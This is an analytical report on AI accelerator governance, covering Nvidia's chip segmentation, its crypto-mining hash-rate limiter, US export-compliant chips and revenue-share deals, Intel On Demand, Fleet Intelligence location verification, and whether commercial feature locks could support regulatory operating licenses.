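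In September 2025 Nvidia announced a further split within its data center range. The Rubin CPX was to use a type of memory common in graphics cards, at less than half the cost per gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, it would move two terabytes of data a second to and from memory, compared with 20.5 for the standard Rubin. Such a chip suits a shortage of HBM because it uses none, whereas a locked Rubin would use as much as an unlocked one. The weaker chips that Nvidia has made for China to satisfy export limits are a different case, since a government determined how much their performance had to be reduced.

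Nvidia uses contracts to keep its gaming and data center products apart. Since late 2017, the license for its GeForce drivers, the software that lets a computer use the gaming cards, has forbidden data center use except for blockchain processing. Without that term, a cloud company could use gaming cards for some kinds of work and avoid the data center price. The clause serves the same purpose as the resale bans on McAfee's list, and it depends on customers obeying it.

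Nvidia also sells its AI Enterprise software suite by subscription for each accelerator that runs it. A separate product lets several virtual machines (simulated computers that run on one real one) share a graphics chip, and a virtual machine without a license runs at reduced performance. This licensing is the closest thing in Nvidia's range to an Intel-style commercial license. The check is in the software, though, and an owner who doesn't need virtual machines can use the whole chip without that license.

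### The end of Intel On Demand

Intel On Demand remains the most extensive attempt to sell dormant capacity in data center chips. In November 2025 Intel archived the program's public code repository, so the code can still be read but is no longer updated. Tom's Hardware, citing the Linux news site Phoronix, reports that Intel had also removed most of the program's documents from its website, leaving some old PDFs, and had largely stopped talking about it. Tom's Hardware concludes from this that Intel has abandoned the idea and won't use it in the next generation of Xeons.

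The conclusion is a reasonable inference, but Tom's Hardware quotes no statement from Intel confirming or explaining the end of the program.

If Intel did drop the program, that is some evidence against locked capacity, because Intel had already solved the engineering and had the sales channels. The cause is unclear. Customers may have resented paying twice, as the critics expected, or found the licenses too much trouble to manage. They may also have had little use for the particular blocks on offer, in which case licenses to unlock something everyone wants, such as raw computing speed, might have sold better. Intel also faced a strong rival in AMD and had less power over prices than Nvidia has now.

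On Demand was also never tested in a shortage. Nvidia does not lock capacity in 2026 because it can sell every full accelerator it makes, and that reason would disappear if supply caught up with demand.

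## Chips weakened by use or by destination

Most of the cut-down chips described so far do less than the full version regardless of who owns them or what they run. Nvidia has also sold a graphics card that slowed down for one kind of work, and it has designed weaker chips for customers in China. These cases are the most relevant to governance, because a regulator usually cares less about a chip's speed than about who has it and what they do with it.

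### Slowing down the miners

In early 2021, gamers were competing for graphics cards with cryptocurrency miners, who earn coins by repeating a calculation called hashing as fast as they can. Nvidia's gaming cards were very good at hashing, and they were already scarce at launch. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is halving the hash rate of RTX 3060* described a worry about the upcoming RTX 3060, which would be cheaper than others in its series. Miners who linked enough of them together might do as well as they would with the more expensive cards.

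A week before the card went on sale, Wuebbling (2021) announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that its driver would look for signs of the algorithm used to mine Ethereum and, if it found them, cut the hash rate by around 50 percent. Ethereum was then the main target of miners with graphics cards. Games would run as before. Nvidia said its aim was to get the cards to gamers.

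Nvidia also launched a separate line for professional miners, the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP). These cards had no display outputs, which made them useless for games but easier to cool when packed together. Wuebbling wrote that they did not meet the specifications for a GeForce card, so selling them did not reduce the supply for gamers. If so, the CMP let Nvidia sell chips that it could not have sold as gaming cards, much like a binned model. The RTX 3060, by contrast, was capable of mining at full speed.

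Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Limits RTX 3060 Hash Rate* called the mining cards the carrot and the slowdown the stick. In earlier shortages, some card makers had sold mining-only cards without slowing their gaming cards, which AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* judged a poor remedy. Mining-only cards give miners little reason to stop buying gaming cards that mine just as well.

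Suppose a card earns a miner $3 a day, uses 50 cents of electricity a day and will run for 300 days, so it is worth $750 to the miner. At half the hash rate it earns $1.50 a day. If it still uses 50 cents of electricity, its worth to the miner falls 60 percent, to $300. A gamer who would pay $400 for the card with or without the limit would still buy it at $350, but the miner, who used to gain $400 at that price, would now lose $50. Buying a second card to make up for the lost hash rate would double the miner's loss.

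Weakening gaming cards for mining is close to McAfee's ideal crimp, which lowers a product's value only to the buyers who would pay most. Once miners had less reason to buy the gaming card, Nvidia could charge them up to $750 for a mining card and gamers $350 for a gaming card, without making the gaming card worse for gaming.

Nvidia could instead have raised the price of every card and sold to whoever paid. It may have preferred gamers because they would keep buying cards after mining stopped being profitable, though Wuebbling did not give this reason in the announcement. Nvidia also had no contract term it could use to restrict mining, because the blockchain exception in its GeForce driver license covers it.

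Pricing by use depends on the seller's software recognizing the use. Nvidia's driver looked for one algorithm, so the limit did not cover other kinds of mining. The customers a limit slows down also have the most reason to remove it. In the example, removing it would be worth $450 a card to a miner and nothing to a gamer. Nvidia's limit lapsed within weeks and the company had to reinstate it, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*.

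Nvidia sold no commercial license to remove the limit. A miner who wanted full speed had to buy a different card.

### Four chips and three limits

An *export-compliant chip* is one whose maker reduced its performance to fall within a government's export limit. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the limits discussed here, citing China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030 and its work on supercomputers (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). According to CSET, the limits were meant to keep China from using large AI systems to develop weapons, by restricting the chips needed to train the most advanced models.

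The limits use total processing performance, or TPP, which is roughly the number of trillions of calculations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the H200's speed as 989.5 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of 15,832. The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, was at least 600 gigabytes a second.

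| Nvidia chip | Limit it met | What Nvidia cut |
|---|---|---|
| A800 | 2022: interconnect below 600 gigabytes a second | Interconnect, from the A100's 600 to 400 |
| H800 | 2022: the same | Interconnect, from the H100's 900 to 400 |
| H20 | 2023: TPP below 2,400, with low density | TPP, from the H100's 15,800 or so to 2,368 |
| H200 | 2026: TPP below 21,000, and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second | Nothing |

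The A800 and H800 kept all the computing performance of the chips they came from, because a chip only had to fall below one of the two thresholds. A company running its work on a few chips would hardly have noticed the difference, but one training a large model would have, because training spreads the work over thousands of chips that have to keep exchanging results. So in principle, the Bureau had picked a parameter that mattered most for the use it feared.

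A year later the Bureau decided that the cut had not done enough. CSET reports that the Bureau believed such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability." The Chinese AI company DeepSeek gave a well-known demonstration of this in December 2024, when it reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, with software designed to make the most of the slower interconnect.

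The 2023 rule therefore dropped interconnect speed and controlled data center chips by TPP and *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor's silicon in square millimeters. The Bureau wanted to cover chips below the old limits that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications," as quoted by Export Compliance Daily. CSET suggests that officials may also have worried about Chinese companies buying weaker chips in greater numbers. Because buyers can make up for slower chips in this way, a general cut in speed is a poor way to sort them.

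Under the new rule, Nvidia could sell China a data center chip without applying for a license if its TPP was below 2,400 and its density was below 3.2. The H20 had a TPP of 2,368, which is 99 percent of the limit, and a density of about 2.9.

The density limit raised the cost of making a freely exportable chip. A chip with a TPP of 2,368 needs at least 740 square millimeters of silicon to stay under a density of 3.2, which is about as large as a factory can easily produce. A small chip with the same computing performance would have been cheaper to make but too dense to export freely. The rule therefore steered Nvidia toward a large chip that did a fraction of the work it could have done. The result was much like a damaged good, though the damage was due more to the regulator than to the seller's pricing.

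Nvidia's H20 had 15 percent of the H100's computing performance, but its memory was better. It had 96 gigabytes, compared with 80 for the standard H100, and could read it at 4 terabytes a second instead of 3.35. The H20 was much worse than the H100 at training models, which takes a great deal of calculation. But a chip that runs a finished model and produces text a word at a time often spends longer waiting for memory than calculating, so the H20 could compete with the H100 at that work.

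The US government responded by restricting sales based on the capabilities Nvidia had not cut. In April 2025 Nvidia told its shareholders that it would need a license to sell China the H20, or any other chip with the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth.

The H200 is a different case because Nvidia did not weaken it. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for chips of this class with case-by-case review, provided the chip was already on sale in the United States. Officials appear to have set the limits to fit existing products. The H200 falls well within them, and AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, has a TPP of 20,800 against a limit of 21,000. China would get an older standard chip, while Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation newer, stayed off limits.

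The 2026 rule also sets conditions unrelated to the chip's design. For each model, the total computing performance an exporter sends to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers. The exporter must list certain remote users and describe how the buyer will keep military users out. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips perform as the application describes.

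### What the seller cuts and what the regulator wants cut

*Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?*, by William Reinsch of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, treats chips like the H20 as entirely predictable. Reinsch recalls that in 1983 the US put a tariff on Japanese motorcycles with engines larger than 700 cubic centimeters (cc). Within a few months, dealers were offering 695cc models. Riders lost almost nothing by choosing one, and the makers avoided the tariff.

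A seller that sorts buyers by how much they will pay limits the cheap version to protect sales of the full one. But in a restricted country the maker has no such sales to protect, because buyers there can't legally get the full chip from it.

Suppose the chipmaker in the invented accelerator market could spend $200 a chip on faster memory for its cut-down version. The faster memory would make that version worth $1,000 more to high-value buyers and $300 more to low-value ones. At home, the chipmaker would raise the price of the cut-down chip by $300 to $3,800. High-value buyers could then gain $1,200 by trading down, so the chipmaker would have to lower the price of the full chip from $9,500 to $8,800. It would lose $70,000 on full chips and gain $10,000 on cut-down ones, so it would leave the memory as it was.

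Now suppose the chipmaker sells the cut-down chip in a country where the law bars the full one, to buyers with the same tastes as the high-value buyers at home. They would pay $4,000 for the chip, or $5,000 with faster memory. Adding the faster memory earns the chipmaker another $800 per chip, so it has a strong incentive to keep improving the parts that the law doesn't cap. The buyers who value those improvements most may be the ones the regulator fears.

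A regulator and a seller using the ideal crimp both want damage that spares some buyers and falls heavily on others, but the seller targets the buyers who would pay most, while the regulator targets a dangerous use. At home, both can end up targeting the same buyers. A company training an enormous model probably values a full chip highly, and a seller would gladly offer it a cheap chip that trains badly if that persuaded it to buy the expensive one. Abroad, such a company is the seller's best customer for whatever chips the law still allows.

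Supporters of export limits can reply that a regulator can succeed even if the seller doesn't share its aim, as long as it caps something that the feared use requires and other uses barely need. The seller will then preserve the harmless uses for its own profit, probably more skillfully than any official could. The 2023 rule tried to do this for gaming. CSET explains that chips designed and marketed for purposes other than data centers came under control only above a TPP of 4,800, and even then faced a lighter procedure. The RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card at the time, needed only an expedited license for China, while the H100 needed a full license, which the Bureau would probably deny.

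The reply is right in principle, but the record since 2022 suggests that a well-chosen threshold is hard to find and does not last. Interconnect speed looked like a good choice until engineers learned to work around it. The limit on computing performance worked as intended for a while by making the H20 a poor chip for training, but officials then objected to the chip's memory as well. CSET reported that the Biden administration expected to update the rules every year. Such frequent changes also give chipmakers a reason to design as close to the current thresholds as they can, since a chip with a wide margin earns less now and may be illegal to export next year anyway.

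Export limits are also less precise than the limit on mining. Nvidia's driver slowed mining itself, whereas an export limit reduces a general capability, which slows any harmless work that needs it as well as the unwanted work. But an export limit is harder to get around, because it does not depend on software detecting what the owner is doing.

### A share for the government

In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell their China chips again if they paid the US government 15 percent of the revenue. Reinsch found no precedent for charging an export fee and saw two legal obstacles. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports from any state, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government from charging for an export license. The first obstacle might not apply to the many chips that ship from Taiwan. It was unclear who could sue other than the two companies,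 which had agreed to pay.

His larger objection was ethical. He thought the deal signaled that national security was for sale and that large companies could buy the regulation they wanted.

Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) argued that if the H20 was too dangerous to export, the government should have blocked it, because a 15 percent levy would do nothing about the danger. It added that the deal could make allies harder to persuade. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea had restricted their own companies' sales to China at considerable cost, partly because Washington told them that security required it.

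A charge can reduce a risky trade without banning it, as a pollution tax does, but only if it is large enough to discourage sales. Suppose a chip costs 25 cents to make for every dollar of its price, about the average across Nvidia's business. The seller earns 75 cents on the dollar with no charge, 60 cents after paying 15 percent and 50 cents after paying 25 percent, so it still has reason to make every sale. The charge mostly moves profit from the company to the government, which then collects more when China buys more.

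The charge has more effect in a shortage, when the seller can choose its customers. A chipmaker that could sell the same chip elsewhere at the same price, without paying the charge, would rather do that. In a shortage, the charge therefore reinforces the 2026 rule's requirement that exports to China not delay orders from US customers.

The government asked for a higher payment for the H200. According to JD Supra, Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that the United States would allow the sales in exchange for 25 percent. He called the payment a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Bureau's rule of January 2026 does not mention a payment. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* explains that the arrangement instead put a 25 percent tariff on eligible chips that enter the United States on their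 way to China. Nvidia's supplier TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the rule's testing requirement brings the chips into the United States. A tariff on imports is formally neither a tax on exports nor a fee for a license, so it may avoid both of Reinsch's legal obstacles, but it does not answer the objection that a payment does not make a dangerous sale safer.

Neither arrangement has produced much so far. At the end of August 2025, Nvidia's Colette Kress told investors that the government had not published a regulation to put the 15 percent share into effect (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia had sold no H20s to China that quarter, but estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the next one if political problems were resolved. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's next earnings call, the large orders never came and H20 sales were about $50 million, 15 percent of which is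 $7.5 million.

The H200 has done better, but only briefly. Nvidia had shipped the first ones to China by August 2026 but still forecast no data center revenue from the country, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026). In the quarter that ended on October 25, it sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data center products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Nvidia did not disclose how much of this came from the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. The $2.4 billion was about 2 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue for the quarter.

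On November 17 Kress, by then interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping these products to China. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* reports that the company expects revenue of about $130 billion in the current quarter and assumes that none of it will come from data center computing products sold to China.

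US policy may tighten again. In early December, Congress was close to barring sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, the journalist Eastland reported. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued against strict controls that week. But he also planned to tell lawmakers that there must be boundaries and that not every sale should be permitted, according to the Associated Press article *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Tells House Panel* (2026).

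Beijing has been at least as much of an obstacle. Washington approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, but the Chinese government has restricted imports of the H200 to reduce the country's dependence on US technology. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Those chips had met the US limit at full performance, and Chinese companies were short of computing power.

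## The case that commercial locks could pay for operating licenses or make them familiar

A chipmaker weakens an export-compliant chip once, before it ships. An operating license would stay in force after the sale, and someone has to pay for the systems that support it. On the optimistic view, chipmakers will build much of those systems to sell commercial licenses. A regulator could then add its own license at little extra cost, and buyers would already be used to needing permission.

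This view assumes that both kinds of license need the same parts, that revenue from commercial licenses would cover the cost of those parts, that commercial security is strong enough for a regulator, and that buyers used to one kind of license will accept the other. Even if they had no features to sell, chipmakers might build licensing mechanisms because a government might then let them sell chips in more places.

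### The parts both locks need

Petrie's design for an operating license, which a maker could deliver as a firmware update, depends on three security features. *Firmware verification* ensures that the chip runs only firmware its maker has signed. *Rollback protection* stops the chip from running older versions, since an owner could otherwise go back to a signed version without the license check. *Secure non-volatile memory* keeps its contents without power, and the owner can't rewrite it. A working scheme also needs a secret key in each chip, so that the chip can prove its identity, and a service that issues the licenses.

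| Part | What an operating license uses it for | Does a commercial lock need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification | Keeps the owner from loading firmware that skips the license check | Yes |
| Rollback protection | Keeps the owner from returning to firmware without the check | Yes |
| Secure non-volatile memory | Holds the chip's identity and a record of used licenses | Yes for the identity, but the record matters only if the vendor sells prepaid use |
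| Device keys | Let a chip prove which chip it is and what firmware it runs | Useful but not essential, since an unchangeable device number can tie a license to one chip |
| License-issuing service | Checks requests and signs licenses | Yes, but the vendor decides who gets a license |

So the overlap is large, and some of these parts are already in use. Petrie infers from Nvidia's product brief that the H100 has all three security features, though the brief does not show how much of the chip's secure memory is free.

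Petrie suggests recording used licenses in the chip's fuses, which nobody can reset, but thinks a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. His sample license lasts a little under six days, so a chip running continuously for four years would need about 250 of them. If each license used one bit and the chip had 100 to spare, each license would have to last about 15 days to cover the four years. A perpetual commercial license needs no such record, because a customer who installs it twice gets nothing new. A maker that planned its secure memory only for perpetual licenses might therefore leave too little for a regulator's licenses.

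An operating license also needs things that most commercial locks do without. One is a trustworthy meter, which a vendor needs only if it charges by use. Another is proof that an owner has used up earlier licenses. Without that proof, an owner could stockpile licenses and keep running its chips for months after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. A vendor has no reason to mind stockpiling, since the customer has paid for every license.

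A regulator also has to decide whether a chip's owner should have a license, whereas a vendor issues one to anyone who pays. Petrie thinks chipmakers should not make that decision, because they might approve doubtful customers to avoid the bad publicity of refusing them. He suggests that they could still distribute approved licenses from their existing servers. That would save the regulator some work, but only while the maker keeps the servers running. The regulator would need the service for as long as the chips were in use, and Intel seems to have dropped On Demand after a few years.

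Shared vocabulary can make the two kinds of license look more alike than they are. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper, notes that some firms already offer "operating licenses" that let them remotely deactivate certain chip features. Those licenses are precedents for the parts in the table. But a license that a firm sells for its own purposes is commercial in the sense used here, and nobody has had to decide whether the customer is dangerous.

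### Who would pay for the shared parts

Suppose the parts that a commercial lock and an operating license both need would cost $200 million to develop. (All figures in this example are invented.) A commercial lock would need another $50 million for things like billing and reseller software. An operating license would need another $150 million for things like the meter, stronger tamper protection and people to review applications. If no chipmaker builds a commercial lock, the public pays $350 million for the shared parts and the license's additional needs.

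If commercial licenses would be worth $300 million to the chipmaker, it would build the lock without help, because the shared parts and its own extras would cost it $250 million. The public would then pay only for the governance extras, which would reduce its cost from $350 million to $150 million.

If commercial licenses would be worth only $100 million, the chipmaker won't build the lock alone, but it would contribute up to $100 million to a joint project that included its commercial extras. The joint project costs $400 million, so the public pays at least $300 million and saves at most $50 million. The saving depends on how well the public negotiates. If it agreed to pay the full $350 million that the lock would cost without the extras, the chipmaker would add them for $50 million and make a $50 million profit.

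| Value of commercial licenses to the chipmaker | Does it build alone? | Lowest public bill |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | Yes | $150 million |
| $250 million | Just breaks even | $150 million |
| $200 million | No | $200 million |
| $100 million | No | $300 million |
| $40 million | No, and it would not pay for its own extras | $350 million |

Between $250 million and $50 million, every dollar of commercial value that disappears adds a dollar to the public bill.

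The government would also have trouble finding out which row applied, just as a chipmaker has trouble finding out what its buyers would pay. A chipmaker that expected $300 million from commercial licenses could claim to expect only $100 million. If the government believed it, the chipmaker would contribute $100 million instead of $250 million, and the public would pay $300 million instead of $150 million. Offering to pay for shared parts before a chipmaker has decided whether to build them could therefore cost the public more than necessary.

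Permanently disabling part of a chip sorts customers by what they will pay just as well as a lock does, so a lock adds only the income from later upgrades. At the $600 per locked chip in the accelerator example, the chipmaker would have to sell about 417,000 locked chips to cover the $250 million. If customers could trade in their chips instead, a lock would be worth $100, and the chipmaker would have to sell 2.5 million.

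The shortage probably leaves locked features with almost no commercial value to Nvidia in late 2026. The company could easily afford a $400 million project, which is about a third of 1 percent of its revenue in the October quarter, but it has little reason to spend the money this way.

Another difficulty is that the shared parts may already exist. If the H100 has the security features Petrie needs, Nvidia must have added them for other reasons, since it sells no commercial licenses for locked parts of that chip. The public would then face a bill of $150 million whether or not anyone sold a commercial license. That helps a regulator, but it leaves little for commercial locks to pay for, because the remaining features are needed only for governance and a vendor selling features has no use for them.

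Chipmakers have two other commercial interests that might cover some of the cost. O'Gara and colleagues point out that customers have bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming chips and connected them to train AI, which breaches Nvidia's terms of service. Nvidia relies on its driver license to prevent this, and a mechanism on the chip could do it more reliably. CNAS describes a version that a regulator might also want, a tamper-resistant limit on how fast gaming chips can exchange data with one another. Gaming cards could then stay free of export limits without becoming a cheap way to build a training cluster. The limit would need firmware verification and rollback protection, but no license service, because nobody would unlock it.

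The other interest is protecting customers' secrets. CNAS reports that leading AI developers want better security for their models, and it argues that research on this would also make governance mechanisms harder to break. The connection is closest in cloud computing, where a developer renting someone else's chips wants its model to be safe even from people who can open the server. An operating license has to withstand the same physical access, since the chip's owner is the one trying to get around it. Customers would pay for that protection because it benefits them, so it may be a better source of funding for operating licenses than a lock they resent.

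### Security that is good enough for a vendor

The two locks face some of the same attacks. A trick that an owner could download and apply to thousands of chips would undermine both a vendor's sales and a regulator's controls. Petrie considers such cheap attacks the most important to prevent. An attack that requires expensive equipment and delicate work on each chip would be much harder to repeat across a large cluster. Petrie also expects an operating license to be simpler to build than Nvidia's mining limit, because the chip would not have to distinguish between kinds of work.

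Software attacks are still a serious problem. Petrie warns that if a maker signs one flawed firmware version, owners who haven't updated past it can exploit the flaw indefinitely. A vendor's restriction can fail quickly, as Nvidia's mining limit did within weeks.

The locks differ more in what an owner gains by breaking them. In the accelerator example, unlocking a cheap chip is worth at most $6,000, so nobody would spend more than that to break the lock, and the vendor has no need to make it much stronger. Breaking the lock behind an operating license is worth the full $10,000 to a high-value buyer, and perhaps more in a country where nobody can legally buy the chip. Some attackers may also work for governments, which don't need to profit from the attack. CNAS says commercial mechanisms, including the H100's protections for customers' data, are typically not designed to resist well-resourced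 attackers with physical access to the hardware.

A vendor can also accept a rate of loss that may be far too high for a regulator. Suppose a chipmaker sells 100,000 locked chips and the owners of 5 percent of them break the lock. The chipmaker loses at most 5,000 fees of $6,000, or $30 million, and probably much less, since many of those owners would never have paid. If stopping them would cost more than it loses, it should tolerate them. But the 5,000 chips could all be in one building, and DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on only 2,048 H800s. A regulator that stopped 95 percent of evasion could still have failed at its main task. Smuggling may cost the vendor nothing, because someone has paid for each smuggled chip. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said he believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips, according to the Los Angeles Times'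 *I need to be more careful* (2026).

A regulator could start from commercial parts and strengthen them, but this would save less. If it had to replace $80 million of the shared parts because they were too easy to break, the public cost in the first row of the table would rise from $150 million to $230 million. That is still well below $350 million, so sharing would save money even if commercial security were weak. Petrie makes a similar case for starting with firmware. The form of the licenses and the approval process could stay the same when a more secure chip became available.

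### Whether buyers would get used to it

Buyers might get used to operating licenses in two senses. They could learn the routine of collecting device numbers, requesting licenses and installing them before the old ones expire, or they could stop objecting to someone else being able to switch off their hardware.

Commercial licenses could plausibly make operators familiar with the routine of licensing chips. Intel On Demand's customers installed activation keys for each processor, and operators who use Nvidia's virtual machine software already know that performance drops without a license. Accepting operating licenses is harder, partly because a customer who buys a locked chip gets a lower price in return, while one who needs an operating license pays full price for a chip that can do less without permission.

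The nearest thing to a real test with AI accelerators is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves to monitor their accelerators for overheating, power spikes and failing parts. The company said the software could not change a chip's configuration and that its chips contained no kill switches. TRT World reported at the time that Nvidia had privately demonstrated a way to estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers.

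The method works because signals take time to travel. In optical fiber, light covers about 200 kilometers in a thousandth of a second. If a server sends a message to a chip and gets the answer back in that time, the chip can't be more than about 100 kilometers away. An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying the answer, but can't speed up the signal to make it look closer. The method is therefore well suited to showing that a chip is still near a server in a permitted country.

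Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026, free of charge. According to Nvidia, a small program on each server collects measurements and sends them to the service. On Blackwell and Rubin chips, the service can also check that no one has tampered with the accelerator. The chip signs a description of its state with a built-in key, and an Nvidia server compares the description with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia runs the check daily or when the customer asks. The service monitors older Hopper chips, such as the H100, without this check.

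On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require non-US "neoclouds," companies that specialize in renting out AI computing, to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia said the tool covered over 100,000 data center accelerators, and that the number was growing. Even if all of these were Rubins at $55,000 each, they would have cost $5.5 billion, about 5 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the October quarter alone. Nvidia set no deadline for the neoclouds to comply, and Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) noted that the company had not said what would happen to those that refuse.

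Fleet Intelligence reports a chip's identity and location but does not lock the chip. Nvidia might learn that a chip was in a forbidden country, but it would have no technical means of shutting the chip off, as TechSpot explained when the software was new. The location is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News, which relays CSET's figures at third hand, so the tool can't reliably tell neighboring data centers apart. It also can't show who is using a chip, which matters when customers in another country can rent it remotely.

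These events support the optimistic view in one respect. Within a year, Nvidia turned an optional tool for keeping data centers running into a requirement for some customers. The tool uses the device keys and remote checks that an operating license would need. A regulator could use the tool's reports, for example, to refuse to renew licenses for chips that had stopped reporting. Nvidia had previously resisted proposals in Congress for tracking devices in its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*, so this was a considerable change in its position.

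But customers' willingness to install the tool is little evidence that they would accept a lock. Nvidia assured them that the software could only read data and could not control anything, whereas a lock could stop their chips, and many customers fear a remote shutdown.

It is also doubtful that familiarity explains why customers accept the tool. In Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, says his firm will gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helps its customers in Malaysia win approval. New US rules have made it harder for them to get accelerators. His reason is access to chips, which would apply equally to a customer who had never seen a commercial license.

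### Selling where the maker otherwise could not

A chipmaker might add an operating license even if it earned nothing from the licenses themselves, because a government would then let it sell chips that it otherwise couldn't. Petrie suggests this as the incentive for Nvidia and its competitors. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security had asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large AI models, and had said that it could exempt chips with such hardware from some export controls.

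CNAS developed the idea in its December 2024 paper as *conditional export licensing*, in which the government grants export licenses more or less readily depending on the chip's security features. Its example is location verification. At the time, applications to sell advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates or Vietnam had a presumption of approval. Under the proposal, only chips that could verify their location would keep that presumption, and the rest would face a presumption of denial. The scheme would later extend to other mechanisms, including tamper-resistant offline licensing. It threatens chipmakers at least as much as it rewards them, since a maker that did nothing would lose sales it was already making.

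O'Gara and colleagues think a government might need extreme confidence in such mechanisms before it would relax existing export controls. They consider it more feasible to use the mechanisms to keep controls from spreading to countries that are neither adversaries nor close allies. New US rules in November 2026 extended controls to countries of this kind. Martin reports that companies now need a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau says have a higher than normal risk of diversion. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia has stopped shipping to the first four.

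Selling one more chip is worth far more to a chipmaker than selling a few more features. In the invented accelerator market, a full chip sold to a new high-value customer earns $8,500, while the lock earns an average of $600 per locked chip. If the chipmaker alone had to pay $350 million for an operating license, it would recover the money by selling about 41,000 chips that it couldn't otherwise have sold, at no cost to the public. Paying for the whole $400 million project by selling features would take about 667,000 locked chips.

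The comparison assumes that opening another market lets the maker sell more chips. In a shortage, the maker could have sold a chip in the United States instead of Malaysia, so another market adds to its profit only if customers there pay more. If they paid $1,000 more per chip, the maker would need to sell them 350,000 chips to recover its $350 million. The shortage therefore weakens both sources of money, but a fall in demand would affect them differently. The maker could lose its motive to lock capacity, while each additional market would become more valuable because the maker would have chips left over.

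Market access makes an operating-license mechanism worth money to the maker only if the mechanism is needed to get that access. The H200 shows how easily this condition can fail. Such a mechanism did not count in the chip's favor under the Bureau's main conditions for selling it to China, and a feature that satisfies Washington cannot force Beijing to admit the chips. Buyers must also prefer a chip with an operating license to what a rival will sell them without one.

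A maker also has to believe that the offer will last. Petrie estimates that it would take two to four years before more secure hardware could ship in new chips, and US rules on chip exports to China changed in 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026. If a maker designed a chip to qualify for an exemption, the exemption might disappear, or a competitor might no longer need it, before the first chip was sold. CNAS wanted the Commerce Department to define in advance which features would protect a chip from new restrictions, partly to reduce this risk.

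A firmware version would be much less risky. Petrie roughly estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, and the maker could install it on chips it has already sold. If the law could not compel owners to update, he suggests making the update a condition for easy approval of their next purchase, which would give customers the same incentive as the maker. He wants auditors with no ties to the chipmakers to test the design, since a maker may care most about keeping it cheap and not disrupting its customers. An owner with the right equipment could defeat the firmware version by altering the hardware. That may be acceptable for sales to countries where the main worry is an occasional diverted shipment, but a government that feared a well-funded buyer would probably wait for the better chip.

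## The case that the seller's interest and the regulator's conflict

A chipmaker uses a commercial license to keep out buyers who won't pay, but a regulator that issues operating licenses has to refuse some buyers who would pay more than anyone else. In the invented accelerator market, high-value buyers would pay up to $10,000 for a full chip. Suppose five more buyers want chips for work the regulator is trying to prevent, and each would pay $15,000 because few sellers will supply them. A chipmaker that sorts customers by how much they will pay would serve those five first, and any price high enough to turn them away would also turn away everyone else.

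A regulator has to find out who its applicants are and what they plan to do, or attach conditions that dangerous buyers can't accept. Suppose an operating license obliges the owner to admit inspectors, which costs an honest company $50 a chip each year in staff time. A company hiding weapons work could not admit them. The condition resembles McAfee's ideal crimp, since it hurts only the buyers it is aimed at. But a seller uses a crimp to push its best customers toward the expensive chip. Inspections would drive some of those customers away and make the chip worth slightly less to the rest, so the seller would rather not have them.

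| | Commercial license | Operating license |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the issuer refuses | Buyers who don't pay | Buyers whose use or location the regulator considers dangerous, whatever they would pay |
| What expiry means | A payment is due | The regulator reviews the owner again |
| Who holds the signing key | The vendor | The regulator, or someone acting for it |
| Who gains from a renewal | The vendor, by nearly the whole fee | The owner, and the vendor if it hopes to sell that owner more chips |

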